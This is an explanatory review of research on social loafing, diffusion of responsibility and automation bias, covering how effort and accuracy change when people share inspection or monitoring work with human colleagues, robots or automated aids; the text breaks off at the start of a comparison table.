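# Social loafing and reduced human effort beside AI teammates and checkers

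## Why do people work less hard when a task is shared?

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because others share it. Psychologists first measured it in people pulling ropes and shouting, using force and noise as measures of effort. They have since looked for it in sports teams, offices and inspection work. Many safety-critical jobs rely on a redundant check, a second inspection of the same item that should catch what the first one missed. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the examples of two radiologists reading one mammogram and two nurses calculating the same drug dose. In some workplaces the other checker is now a robot or an AI system. A second inspection is worth paying for only if both checkers look carefully, and psychologists had reasons to doubt this long before one of the checkers was a machine.

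### Lost effort or poor coordination?

Discussions of this question usually start with Max Ringelmann's rope-pulling figures. For decades psychologists knew them only through a short summary published in 1927 by Walther Moede, a German industrial psychologist, and they assumed Ringelmann was German too. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, went back to the original article and found that he was a French agricultural engineer who gathered his data in the 1880s. He was mainly comparing methods of pushing and pulling a load, and the comparison of single workers with groups was a side interest.

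*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives a secondhand version of the figures, in which one man pulled 63 kg on average, three men together pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg. Eight men pulling at their solo rate would have reached 504 kg, so each man in the group of eight averaged 49% of what he could pull alone. The figure was 85% in groups of three and 93% in pairs.

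Such totals have two possible explanations. People pulling on one rope may pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions, which wastes force even when everyone tries hard. Or each person may try less hard. The psychologist Ivan Steiner, who distinguished these as coordination loss and motivation loss, attributed Ringelmann's result mainly to coordination loss. Ringelmann had done the same, though he knew that motivation might play a part. Deciding between the explanations requires an experiment that removes one of the two causes.

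Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, tested whether people pull a rope less hard in a group even when coordination is not a problem. They first repeated Ringelmann's original experiment with 102 male students in 17 groups of six. Output per man fell with the second and third puller and then barely changed. In the next study, 36 men took part one at a time, each with five confederates who posed as participants. Everyone wore a blindfold, on the pretext that the study was about visual feedback. The real participant stood at the first position, the confederate behind him swayed the rope slightly, and there were occasional sounds of exertion. Nobody else pulled, so poor coordination could not reduce his output. None of the men became suspicious, and they still pulled less when they believed others were pulling with them.

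Latané and colleagues saw a weakness in this design. Participants who were not pulling watched those who were, so a man pulling alone had the largest audience, of five. People often try harder at simple tasks when others watch, so Ingham's men may have made an extra effort when alone rather than reduced their effort in a group.

They therefore moved to a task in which they could keep the audience constant. In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students sat in a semicircle in a soundproof laboratory. They clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds, alone, in pairs, in fours and in sixes. Sound pressure per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. But sound waves partly cancel each other and voices point in different directions, so the drop again combined the two kinds of loss.

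The second experiment separated them. Six new groups wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of six people shouting, so that nobody could hear himself or the others. On some trials the experimenters switched one man's headphones to different instructions. He heard that one other person, or all the others, would shout with him, while everyone else heard that he would shout alone. The table compares both sham-group studies with the real groups.

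| Experiment | Group size | Output per person in real groups (alone = 100%) | Output per person in sham groups (alone = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingham and colleagues, rope | 2 | 91% | 90% |
| | 3 | 82% | 85% |
| | 6 | 78% | 86% |
| Latané and colleagues, shouting | 2 | 66% | 82% |
| | 6 | 36% | 74% |

The loss in sham groups comes only from reduced effort, so any further loss in real groups comes from coordination. In rope pulling, reduced effort accounted for nearly all of the loss in groups of two and three and about two thirds of it in groups of six. In shouting, it accounted for 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six. Latané and colleagues put the share at half, which is about right for pairs but slightly high for groups of six.

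A man's shouting fell by 18 percentage points when he believed one other person was shouting with him, and by only eight more when he believed there were five. Latané explained this flattening by proposing that the pressure to work from an experimenter or a boss is divided among the people it falls on, with each additional person making less difference than the one before. A curve of that form, with effort proportional to group size raised to the power of −0.14, fitted the sham-group data well. On that curve, each doubling of the group reduces individual effort by about 9%, but the measured drop from one person to two was twice that. This first drop is the most relevant to redundant checks, since most of them involve two parties.

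Latané and colleagues considered three explanations for why the men put in less effort in groups. Participants might have thought that the others were slacking and reduced their own effort to keep things fair. They might have aimed for a noise that was loud enough rather than as loud as possible, which is easier with help. Or the link between each man's effort and what he got for it might have weakened, because the sound meter recorded only the total and nobody could earn credit or blame for his own part. If the third explanation is right, part of the measured loss could be sensible pacing in a tiring task. Every man shouted both alone and in groups, and he may have saved his voice for the trials in which the experimenters could tell how loud he was.

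Pulling and shouting also differ greatly from inspection. They are additive tasks, where every bit of effort increases the total, whereas a second person who finds the same error in a document adds nothing. Latané and colleagues cite early evidence on mental effort, in which people who evaluated poems and editorials as members of an anonymous group felt that they had put in less thought than people who had sole responsibility. This evidence relies on people's own reports of their effort rather than a measurement of it.

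### Whether to act at all

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less personally responsible for acting because others could act too. It is easy to confuse with social loafing, which became a research topic later. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) is the classic demonstration of diffusion of responsibility.

Darley and Latané timed how long students at New York University took to leave a room and report an emergency, and mainly varied how many other people each student believed were listening. The participants, most of them women, thought they were joining a discussion of college life. Each sat alone in a small room and talked with the others over an intercom that opened one microphone at a time. All the other voices were recordings. The first speaker mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer,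 asked for help, choked and went quiet. The participant could not hear what anyone else was doing. When there was one other listener, the researchers also varied whether that person was a woman, a man, or a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. This made no detectable difference to how fast participants responded, and the few men they tested were no faster than the women.

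Of the students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's microphone cut out. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and 31% among those who believed four others were. Average response times rose from 52 to 93 to 166 seconds. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 people), but the differences were large and consistent across both measures.

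Darley and Latané also asked what this meant for the victim, who had more potential helpers in a larger group. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the percentages above, the victim's chance of help before the microphone cut out is 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. The additional bystanders made almost no difference by that point, because each person in a larger group was less likely to help. Earlier in the seizure, they reduced the victim's chance of help. After 45 seconds, a single bystander had helped in about half of the cases, while a group of five would not yet have produced any help. These groups are hypothetical, since no two real participants heard the same seizure together, but the same arithmetic applies to any arrangement that relies on several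 people to catch one problem.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still undecided about helping when the time ran out, rather than having decided against it.

The seizure experiment measured whether people acted at all, while the rope and shouting experiments measured how hard people tried when everyone took part. A nurse who skips the second calculation of a dose because she assumes her colleague will do it shows something close to diffusion of responsibility. If she does the calculation but hurries through it, that is loafing. The two may well have a common cause, and Latané and colleagues explained both by the division of social pressure among the people present. But they need different measures,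 because diffusion of responsibility leads to missing checks, while loafing reduces the time and care people put into the checks they do carry out.

### The collective effort model

In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, the latter one of the three who had run the shouting study, drew the scattered explanations together in what they called the collective effort model. According to the model, people work hard in a group only as far as they expect their effort to bring about an outcome they value. The model takes the form of a product:

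motivation = expectancy × instrumentality × valence

Expectancy is how strongly a person believes trying harder will improve her own performance. Instrumentality is how strongly she believes a better performance will bring about a particular outcome. Valence is how much she values that outcome. Motivation is the product of the three, so it is low if any of them is near zero.

Working in a group mostly affects instrumentality, the link between performing well and getting the outcome. When someone works alone, a better performance leads more or less directly to the outcome. In a group, this depends on three links, each of which can be weak: a person's performance has to affect the group's performance, the group's performance has to affect its result, and that result has to bring them something they care about.

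Suppose Maria checks outgoing parcels for wrong items. A careful check gives her a 0.5 chance of spotting a mistake that a quick glance would miss. Stopping a wrong parcel is worth 10 points to her, and the effort of a careful check takes away 2 points. If she works alone, each mistake she spots stops a wrong parcel, so instrumentality is 1 and the product is 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5. That is more than 2, so she checks carefully.

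Now Tom checks the same parcels after Maria, and she believes that he catches 80% of the mistakes. Her own find changes the result only in the 20% of cases that Tom would have missed, so the product falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1, and she only glances at the parcels. If she believes that Tom catches only 20%, the product rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, and she checks carefully. A supervisor can also help by recording who found what. Suppose the credit for a find is worth 4 to Maria, whatever Tom does. This adds 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 to the 1 she had when she believed Tom caught 80%, and the total of 3 is enough for her to check carefully.

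Maria's choice depends on how good she believes Tom is, not on how good he actually is. If he catches only 40% of the mistakes, a careful check is worth 3 to her by her own standards, and she skips it only because she has misjudged him. Her glance is not a mistake under the formula if he does catch 80%.

People sometimes work harder in a group than alone because they expect a partner to do badly, which psychologists call social compensation. The plain product does not predict this, since Maria's motivation beside a poor partner returns almost to its solo level of 5 but does not exceed it. The model predicts social compensation only if the group's result matters more to Maria than her solo result did, for instance because the whole team loses a bonus if too many wrong parcels go out. The Köhler effect is a different kind of gain, in which a weaker member works harder than she would alone,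 either because the group can do no better than its weakest member or because she does not want to fall behind a stronger partner.

Free riding is related to loafing, and economists usually describe it as a calculation. A free rider leaves the work to others because he will share in the benefit anyway. Latané and colleagues reasoned that if a group of *n* people divides its reward equally and nobody can tell the contributions apart, each member gets back only 1/*n* of what his own effort adds, or a sixth in a group of six. Loafing need not involve such reasoning, and Cymek notes that researchers have not settled whether people loaf consciously.

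### How general is the effect?

Karau and Williams tested their model in a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 78 earlier studies. On average, people working collectively put in 0.44 of a standard deviation less effort than people working alone. This is a moderate effect, meaning that the typical person working alone tried harder than roughly two thirds of those working in groups. The effect tended to be smaller among women than among men, which matters because the best-known experiments used only male students.

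The conditions under which the effect appeared are more useful than the average. Evaluation potential, the extent to which others can identify and judge one person's contribution, mattered a great deal, and people loafed when there was none. They also loafed when they expected their co-workers to perform well, when their own contribution duplicated somebody else's, and when the task meant little to them. Where these conditions did not hold, the loss of effort shrank or disappeared. Cymek applies most of these conditions to inspection, and a redundant check fits them closely. It is meant to duplicate another person's work, the partner is often good at the job, and when an error slips past both people, it can be hard to say whose error it was.

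In a later and much larger review, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) pooled 622 effect sizes from research on both effort gains and effort losses in teams, and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. This does not overturn the 1993 result, because they deliberately included studies designed to find gains. It does mean that there is no general rule that people work less hard in a group. Whether people put in more or less effort than they did alone depended mainly on whether the team could do without their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with the others. Evaluation potential also mattered, as it had in 1993, but the meaningfulness of the task, which had mattered a good deal then, did not.

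Field data also support this. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances from individual and relay races and found evidence that teams can increase their members' effort. In a relay, unlike in a sham tug-of-war, each swimmer has a leg that nobody else will swim, and that leg is timed. In ordinary jobs, *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* (2018) reports that people's sense of being indispensable predicted when they worked harder in a team, while competition with colleagues did not reliably predict it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and the study relied on ratings of particular events at work, so it is better evidence that indispensability matters than that it matters more than competition.

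Recent work still finds a loss of effort on tasks that need thought. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), the researchers measured effort by counting each participant's actions and weighting each action by the time it usually takes. By this measure, members of the largest teams put in roughly 30% less effort than people working independently. The loss was about the same for the men who thought they were shouting in a group of six.

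Torka and colleagues found that people's own accounts showed when they had worked harder in a team, but not when they had worked less hard. Surveying inspectors or software engineers about whether they have become less careful will therefore tend to miss loafing, so measurements of time spent, areas searched or errors caught deserve more weight.

### Two terms from research on automation

Engineers and psychologists who study automation use two terms for reduced checking. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself, which leads people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

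Both ideas grew out of research on single operators, typically a pilot or a student at a flight simulator who monitored a machine without a colleague. Researchers in that tradition treated the machine as equipment and compared what operators did with what the machine's reliability called for. Studying loafing requires comparing people who work alone with similar people who have a partner. An inspector who hurries because a colleague will check the part again is loafing, whether or not a machine is involved. A pilot alone in the cockpit who stops watching a fallible autopilot is complacent, but is loafing only if the autopilot counts as a partner.

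## Do two human checkers catch more than one?

Suppose an inspector finds 70% of faulty parts, and a second, equally good inspector then examines every part again. If they work independently, the second finds 70% of the 30% that the first missed, and together they catch 91%. A third inspector would raise the figure to 97.3%. These figures come from the same formula as the seizure victim's chance of help, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the chance that one inspector finds a fault and *n* is the number of inspectors. The formula holds only if each inspector works as hard as she would alone and the inspectors' misses are unrelated.

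Effort can fall a good deal before the second person stops helping. Two inspectors who would each find 70% alone still beat a solo inspector if each finds more than 45% when paired. Better inspectors have less margin, since a pair who would each find 90% alone loses its advantage once each drops to 68%. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), describe a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, in which each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one operator, but larger crews eventually do worse.

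Two inspectors can also miss the same flaws when both are making a full effort. If 20 of 100 flaws are too faint for either inspector to see, and each finds 70 of the other 80, together they find about 79. The second inspector then adds 9 flaws rather than the 21 the formula predicts. Because a small gain from a second inspector doesn't prove loafing, experimenters have to measure effort itself to show it.

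### Two people watching one machine

Some checkers work at the same time, like two pilots monitoring an autopilot. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin ran most of the experiments that measured effort in this arrangement, using a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room.

In the 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues gave 36 people, nearly all students, three jobs to do at once. Each participant was solely responsible for ordering chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and for changing coolant by opening and closing valves. The third job was to watch an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and chose a response. The researchers told everyone that it was fairly reliable but not perfect. Participants could verify a diagnosis by clicking on two readings, and had five seconds to start before the next chamber came up.

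Some participants believed they alone were watching the system. The others met a partner, who then sat behind a partition and monitored the same diagnoses. Partners could not see each other's checks, and they shared a team score, so a failure found by either counted for both.

Solo operators fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85 each. Pairs covered 125 between them, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137, so reduced effort eliminated roughly half of the expected gain from a second checker. The pairs' remaining advantage of 13 diagnoses over solo operators could have been due to chance. Solo operators also checked slightly more as the 48 minutes went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation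 afterwards, which fits Torka and colleagues' finding that people's own accounts do not reveal lost effort.

Two earlier studies with a similar simulation had found the same drop in individual checking, one by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and the other by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in 2013 (*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*). In the 2013 study of 46 people, those with a partner were also more likely to miss a surprise failure. But the solo operators in both studies checked so much that a pair had little room to do better, so the results could not show whether the second person made the plant safer.

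The automation in the 2016 experiment never failed, because the researchers wanted participants to trust it, so the experiment could not show how many failures a pair would catch. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that tested this. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score individually found 25% fewer failures than solo operators, and a pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. By the formula, a 25% drop in individual performance cancels the benefit of a partner only if solo operators find about 89% of failures. If they found fewer, either the partners tended to miss the same failures or the pairs had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

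Psychologists studying aviation had already found that crews did no better than individuals, though they did not measure effort. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared 48 two-person student crews with 48 students who flew a simulated aircraft alone. An automated aid announced events that required a response, but it failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and a second crew member did not significantly change either number. Two independent observers with that miss rate would together have missed only about 0.6 of the unannounced events.

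Loafing is one possible reason, and the division of work is another. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot watched the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reports the same result for unannounced events.

Later researchers cite a 2001 companion study of professional aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues as evidence that crews have no advantage over individuals. However, Skitka notes that the simulation with pilots had no one-person control group, so it can show that two trained pilots still make these errors, but not that they make as many as a pilot working alone.

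### One inspector after another

Other checks happen in sequence, as when a second radiologist reads a mammogram after the first. The second check is blinded if the second person can't see the first person's findings, and nonblinded if she can.

Cymek tested blinded and nonblinded checks in 2024. She expected both inspectors to loaf in blinded checks, because nobody could judge either one's contribution. In nonblinded checks, she expected only the second inspector to loaf, since the first inspector's marks could be judged.

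In the blinded experiment, 60 people searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise and often among similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. The images stayed blurred until participants moved a sharpening tool over them, so Cymek could record how much of each image they uncovered and how long they took. The images appeared in sets of four, and a coloured frame signalled when a set was taking too long, but participants could continue for as long as they liked.

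About a third of the participants worked alone. The others believed that they were the first or second inspector in a team, that their partner would not see their marks, and that only the team's combined result counted. Their computers were not actually connected, and Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors afterwards.

She found no loafing in either position. The three groups spent similar amounts of time on each image and uncovered similar areas. Pairs found 71% of the targets, while solo inspectors found 40%. Two independent inspectors performing at the solo rate would have found 64%. The pairs exceeded this because their members individually found a few more targets than solo inspectors did, though that difference could have been due to chance.

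For the nonblinded experiment, Cymek recruited another group and analyzed data from 57 of them. First inspectors now expected their partner to see their marks. Second inspectors saw marks that they believed were their partner's but that actually came from a script. The script marked every target correctly in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter.

First inspectors spent 8.89 seconds on each image, solo inspectors 7.62 and second inspectors 7.02. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. About two thirds of that difference came from first inspectors taking longer than solo inspectors. Second inspectors did not differ significantly from solo inspectors in time, area searched or targets found, so the experiment did not show that they loafed.

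| Measure | Solo | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded** | | | | |
| Image area searched | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Targets found, out of 9 (average per quarter) | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| **Nonblinded** | | | | |
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Image area searched | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Targets found, out of 9 (last quarter) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
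| False alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

These experiments cannot rule out a modest amount of loafing. Cymek chose group sizes to detect large differences, but the average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis was moderate. The second inspectors also agreed somewhat less than the first that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

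The pair's result in the nonblinded experiment is also slightly artificial. When the scripted marks stopped, the second inspectors searched images that appeared to contain nothing, and Cymek combined their finds with those of first inspectors whose marks they had never seen. In a real team, the second inspectors would have seen an average of four correct marks in that quarter and might have searched the remaining area less carefully.

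Pairs also raised more false alarms than solo inspectors, 3.00 against 1.60 in the blinded experiment and 4.28 against 1.58 in the nonblinded one. The extra false alarms matter little if a miss could mean an undetected cancer and a false alarm only a second look. Cymek concludes that double inspection is less useful where the two kinds of error are about equally serious.

Two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), one blinded and one nonblinded, also favoured pairs. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks, and in both experiments pairs checked more chemicals and found more defects than solo inspectors. The studies of real mammography that Cymek reviews are less consistent. Some found that a second reader slightly increased the number of cancers detected, one found no difference, and in another a high rate of false alarms outweighed the gain. None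 of them measured the radiologists' effort.

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, looked for loafing among people who inspect materials for hidden flaws. In her first experiment, 29 trainees and researchers examined ultrasound images of parts of copper canisters intended for spent nuclear fuel. Each did the task twice, once believing they worked alone and once believing somebody would repeat the task after them. They performed equally well both times. But they missed only about one of the 37 flaws on average, which left little room for a difference, and Bertović did not compare how long they took. Her result agrees with Cymek's evidence that first inspectors do not reduce their effort, but adds little to it.

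### When does a second checker put in less effort?

Cymek and Manzey's nonblinded experiment provides the clearest case of loafing in a sequential check. Second inspectors who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner verified far fewer chemicals than solo inspectors and found fewer defects. They did not put the saved effort into the tasks that only they were responsible for. In the blinded version, neither inspector loafed.

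Seeing the partner's findings cannot fully explain the loafing, though, because the operators in the 2016 plant simulation loafed without seeing each other's checks. One possible reason is that the machine they were checking was nearly always right, so most checks would have changed nothing even without a partner. An inspector who searches raw images has no similar reason to expect her search to add little until she sees what her colleague found.

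Keeping checkers apart may still improve accuracy. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Everyone had a partner, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of pair is more accurate than one person. Cymek reports that in Dutch breast screening, second readers who did not know the first reader's result detected slightly more cancers than those who did, with slightly more false alarms.

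It is harder to keep checkers independent at work than in a laboratory. German nuclear safety standards require the plant owner and an authorised inspector to carry out certain manual ultrasonic tests independently of each other. Practitioners told Bertović that the two inspectors often know each other and have probably seen the results of earlier inspections. In other industries, a supervisor who checks an inspection usually looks only at the reporting sheet.

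The partner's reliability also matters. In 1997, Conte and Jacobs asked people to check a document containing 12 planted errors. Participants spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the first checker was less reliable. The collective effort model predicts this pattern. Domeinski and colleagues also found that operators worked harder to make up for a poor partner.

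Bertović's second experiment suggests that people judge a partner more by the work in front of them than by reputation. She gave 55 people an inspection report and told some of them that the inspector who wrote it had years of experience. The report omitted three flaws, gave the wrong size for eight and listed two that did not exist. Those told about his experience performed no differently from the others, and participants in general rated their own work above his.

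The checkers missed fewer flaws than the inspector whose report they reviewed, and they removed many of his false alarms. Bertović interprets this as social compensation, but she had no solo group for comparison. Anyone who reviews a report with 13 mistakes is likely to correct some of them without extra effort. Cymek says the inspector detected only 66% of the flaws, but by Bertović's own account he detected about 92%, and his report was poor mainly because it gave wrong sizes.

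Competing tasks may make loafing more likely. Cymek and Manzey's second inspectors had two other jobs and cut their checking sharply, while the second inspectors in the 2024 experiment had only the images to search and differed little from people working alone. People with too much to do have a reason to put less effort into work that a colleague is also doing.

But the two experiments differed both in workload and in how easy it was to verify a problem the partner had flagged. In the chemical task, the partner's alert showed only that something was wrong with a product, so verifying it meant going through all the readings. In the image task, a mark showed exactly where to look. Nobody has yet compared the same double check with and without other work, which Cymek names as the next step.

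The evidence that individual feedback matters is stronger, because researchers varied the feedback directly and kept the task the same. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek told some people in pairs to expect feedback on their own performance after the session. These people checked about as much as solo operators and found about as many failures, and their pairs now did better than one person. Manzey and colleagues had earlier found that the same expectation reduced the loss of effort. Such feedback restores evaluation potential. Evaluation potential may also explain why the first inspectors in the nonblinded image search took the longest, since they knew a partner would see every mark they made.

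## Do people inspect less carefully after a robot or an AI has checked?

In the nonblinded chemical task, people checked much less once they saw that the human inspector before them rarely made mistakes. A robot or an inspection program can easily fill the same role, since it often inspects first, marks what it finds and is usually right. Only a few laboratory experiments have tested whether people respond to it the same way.

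In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) asked participants to pack cotton balls into gift bags while doing a second task. Each participant worked beside a human confederate or a robot. In one condition, the two worked separately. In the other, they filled a shared box, and the researchers told participants they would be evaluated jointly with their partner. The researchers expected people to loaf when teamed with either partner, but more with the robot because they would feel less judged by it.

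The number of bags people packed and the number they got wrong did not differ between the conditions, but those who shared a box with the robot reported the least effort. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) later described this difference as a trend. The difference is also hard to reconcile with the collective effort model, because participants thought the robot performed worse than the human, and a weak partner should make people work harder. Onnasch and Panayotidis suggested that counting bags might have been too coarse a measure to reveal a small loss of effort, or that sharing a box might not have felt much like teamwork.

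### A robot that checks circuit boards first

The 2023 experiment used a task that made lapses of attention easier to detect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and the students used a sharpening tool to uncover them, which let the researchers track their searching. Cymek's later mammogram study used the same method. The task lasted about 90 minutes, and the students got no feedback on their performance.

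All participants first watched Panda, an industrial robotic arm, hold a webcam over trays of circuit boards and appear to photograph them one by one. They could then hear it working behind a partition. The solo group believed Panda was inspecting different boards, and they saw no marks on their own. The team group believed Panda had already inspected their boards. They saw its red marks around defects, and the researchers asked them to find anything it had missed and remove any wrong marks. Panda did not inspect anything, and the marks were scripted. Because the robot was in the room for both groups, its presence alone cannot explain a difference between them.

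Each quarter of the experiment contained 80 images and 24 defects. The script marked every defect in the first three quarters. In the last quarter it marked 19 and left five for the participants to find.

The researchers analysed 42 of the 44 students who took part, 22 working alone and 20 with the robot. They had predicted that the robot's partners would search less of each board and spend less time on it, but neither prediction held. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the image area and sped up with practice, from roughly 19 seconds per board in the first quarter to 11 in the last two. Both also said they had put in a lot of effort, done well and felt responsible for the task. But solo participants found an average of 4.23 of the five defects that Panda left unmarked, while the robot's partners found 3.30.

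### Looking without processing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch concluded that the robot's partners had probably kept uncovering each board but paid less attention to what they uncovered. Haste was an unlikely explanation, because the solo participants searched just as fast and found about 80% of all the defects.

They took this idea from earlier work on automated aids. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to identify its cause and order the right repair. For 42 of them, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which they could check by clicking on readings such as tank levels and flow rates. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis before acting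 on it.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

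In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, five of them after a complete check. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have matched the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, just four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

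This is fairly direct evidence that people can carry out a check without taking in the result, though the recall evidence comes from only four people. Some of them may have noticed the low reading but misremembered it because of the diagnosis they had accepted. The students had an aid but no teammate, so the effect can occur without sharing a task with anyone. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch classify it as a form of automation bias. Even if the robot's partners looked at the circuit boards without processing what they saw, that alone would not show social loafing.

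The circuit-board experiment had no comparable recall test. The researchers inferred inattention because participants searched normally but still missed defects, and they proposed testing this idea in future studies by measuring brain activity.

### How strong is the result?

The gap between the groups is small in absolute terms. The 20 people who worked with the robot found 66 of a possible 100 unmarked defects between them, and would have found about 85 at the solo group's rate. Their scores also varied much more than the solo group's, so a few very inattentive participants could account for much of the difference.

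Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch report a p-value of .029, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if the robot made no difference. This appears to be from a one-sided test, which counts only worse performance with the robot. Their test statistic, Z = −1.83, corresponds to a p-value of about .03 in a one-sided test and about .07 in a two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction. The effect size they report fits a slightly larger Z of 1.89, which would make the two-sided value about .06. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but the result would miss the usual .05 threshold in a two-sided test. This was the only one of their three main predictions that the results supported.

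The evidence that both groups tried equally hard also has gaps. The statistical comparisons of search time and area covered only the first three quarters of the experiment, but all five unmarked defects came in the last quarter. Average search times in that quarter look similar, but an average over 80 boards is a poor guide to search times on the few boards with unmarked defects. The robot's partners may also have spent more time on the marked spots and less on everything else.

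The two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers recruited for two separate studies, one on human–robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, so that people would know in advance whether they would work with a robot. Students who choose a robotics study may trust robots more than others do. All the participants were students. In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek told Robohub that the next step should be to test skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

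Finally, nobody in the experiment worked with a human partner, so the result cannot show whether people respond to a robot as they would to a colleague, or whether seeing reliable marks makes anyone worse at finding what was left unmarked.

### Could rare targets explain the gap?

The two groups also differed in how many defects they had to find themselves. About 26% of the boards contained a defect, and participants working alone had to find all of them. Participants working with the robot searched 240 boards with no unmarked defects, then 80 boards with only five. They therefore had little reason to expect to find defects beyond those already marked.

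People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, as summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Experts are also affected. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers than when they searched for the same ones in a set where cancer was common.

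Wolfe's explanation is that people adjust two thresholds: how much evidence they need before they call something a target, and how long they search before giving up. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In the pooled results, rare targets made people much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how well they could tell targets from other things. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, since the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results.

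With the circuit boards, someone who had found nothing outside the robot's marks for an hour might therefore dismiss a faint scratch that a solo inspector would have marked. That could happen without a partner or any loss of effort.

Some details fit this explanation better than others. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. The people who worked with the robot were no faster than those who worked alone, so there is no sign that they gave up earlier. They might still have demanded more evidence before marking a defect.

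The lack of feedback also counts somewhat against it. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and some of the studies they review found no shift without feedback. However, they think feedback matters because people learn from it how rare the targets are. People could also have learned this from the robot's marks, by seeing that most of the defects had already been found.

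In Cymek's nonblinded mammogram experiment, the closest available comparison with a human partner, the second inspectors did about as well as people working alone.

| | Circuit boards, robot partner | Simulated mammograms, human partner |
|---|---|---|
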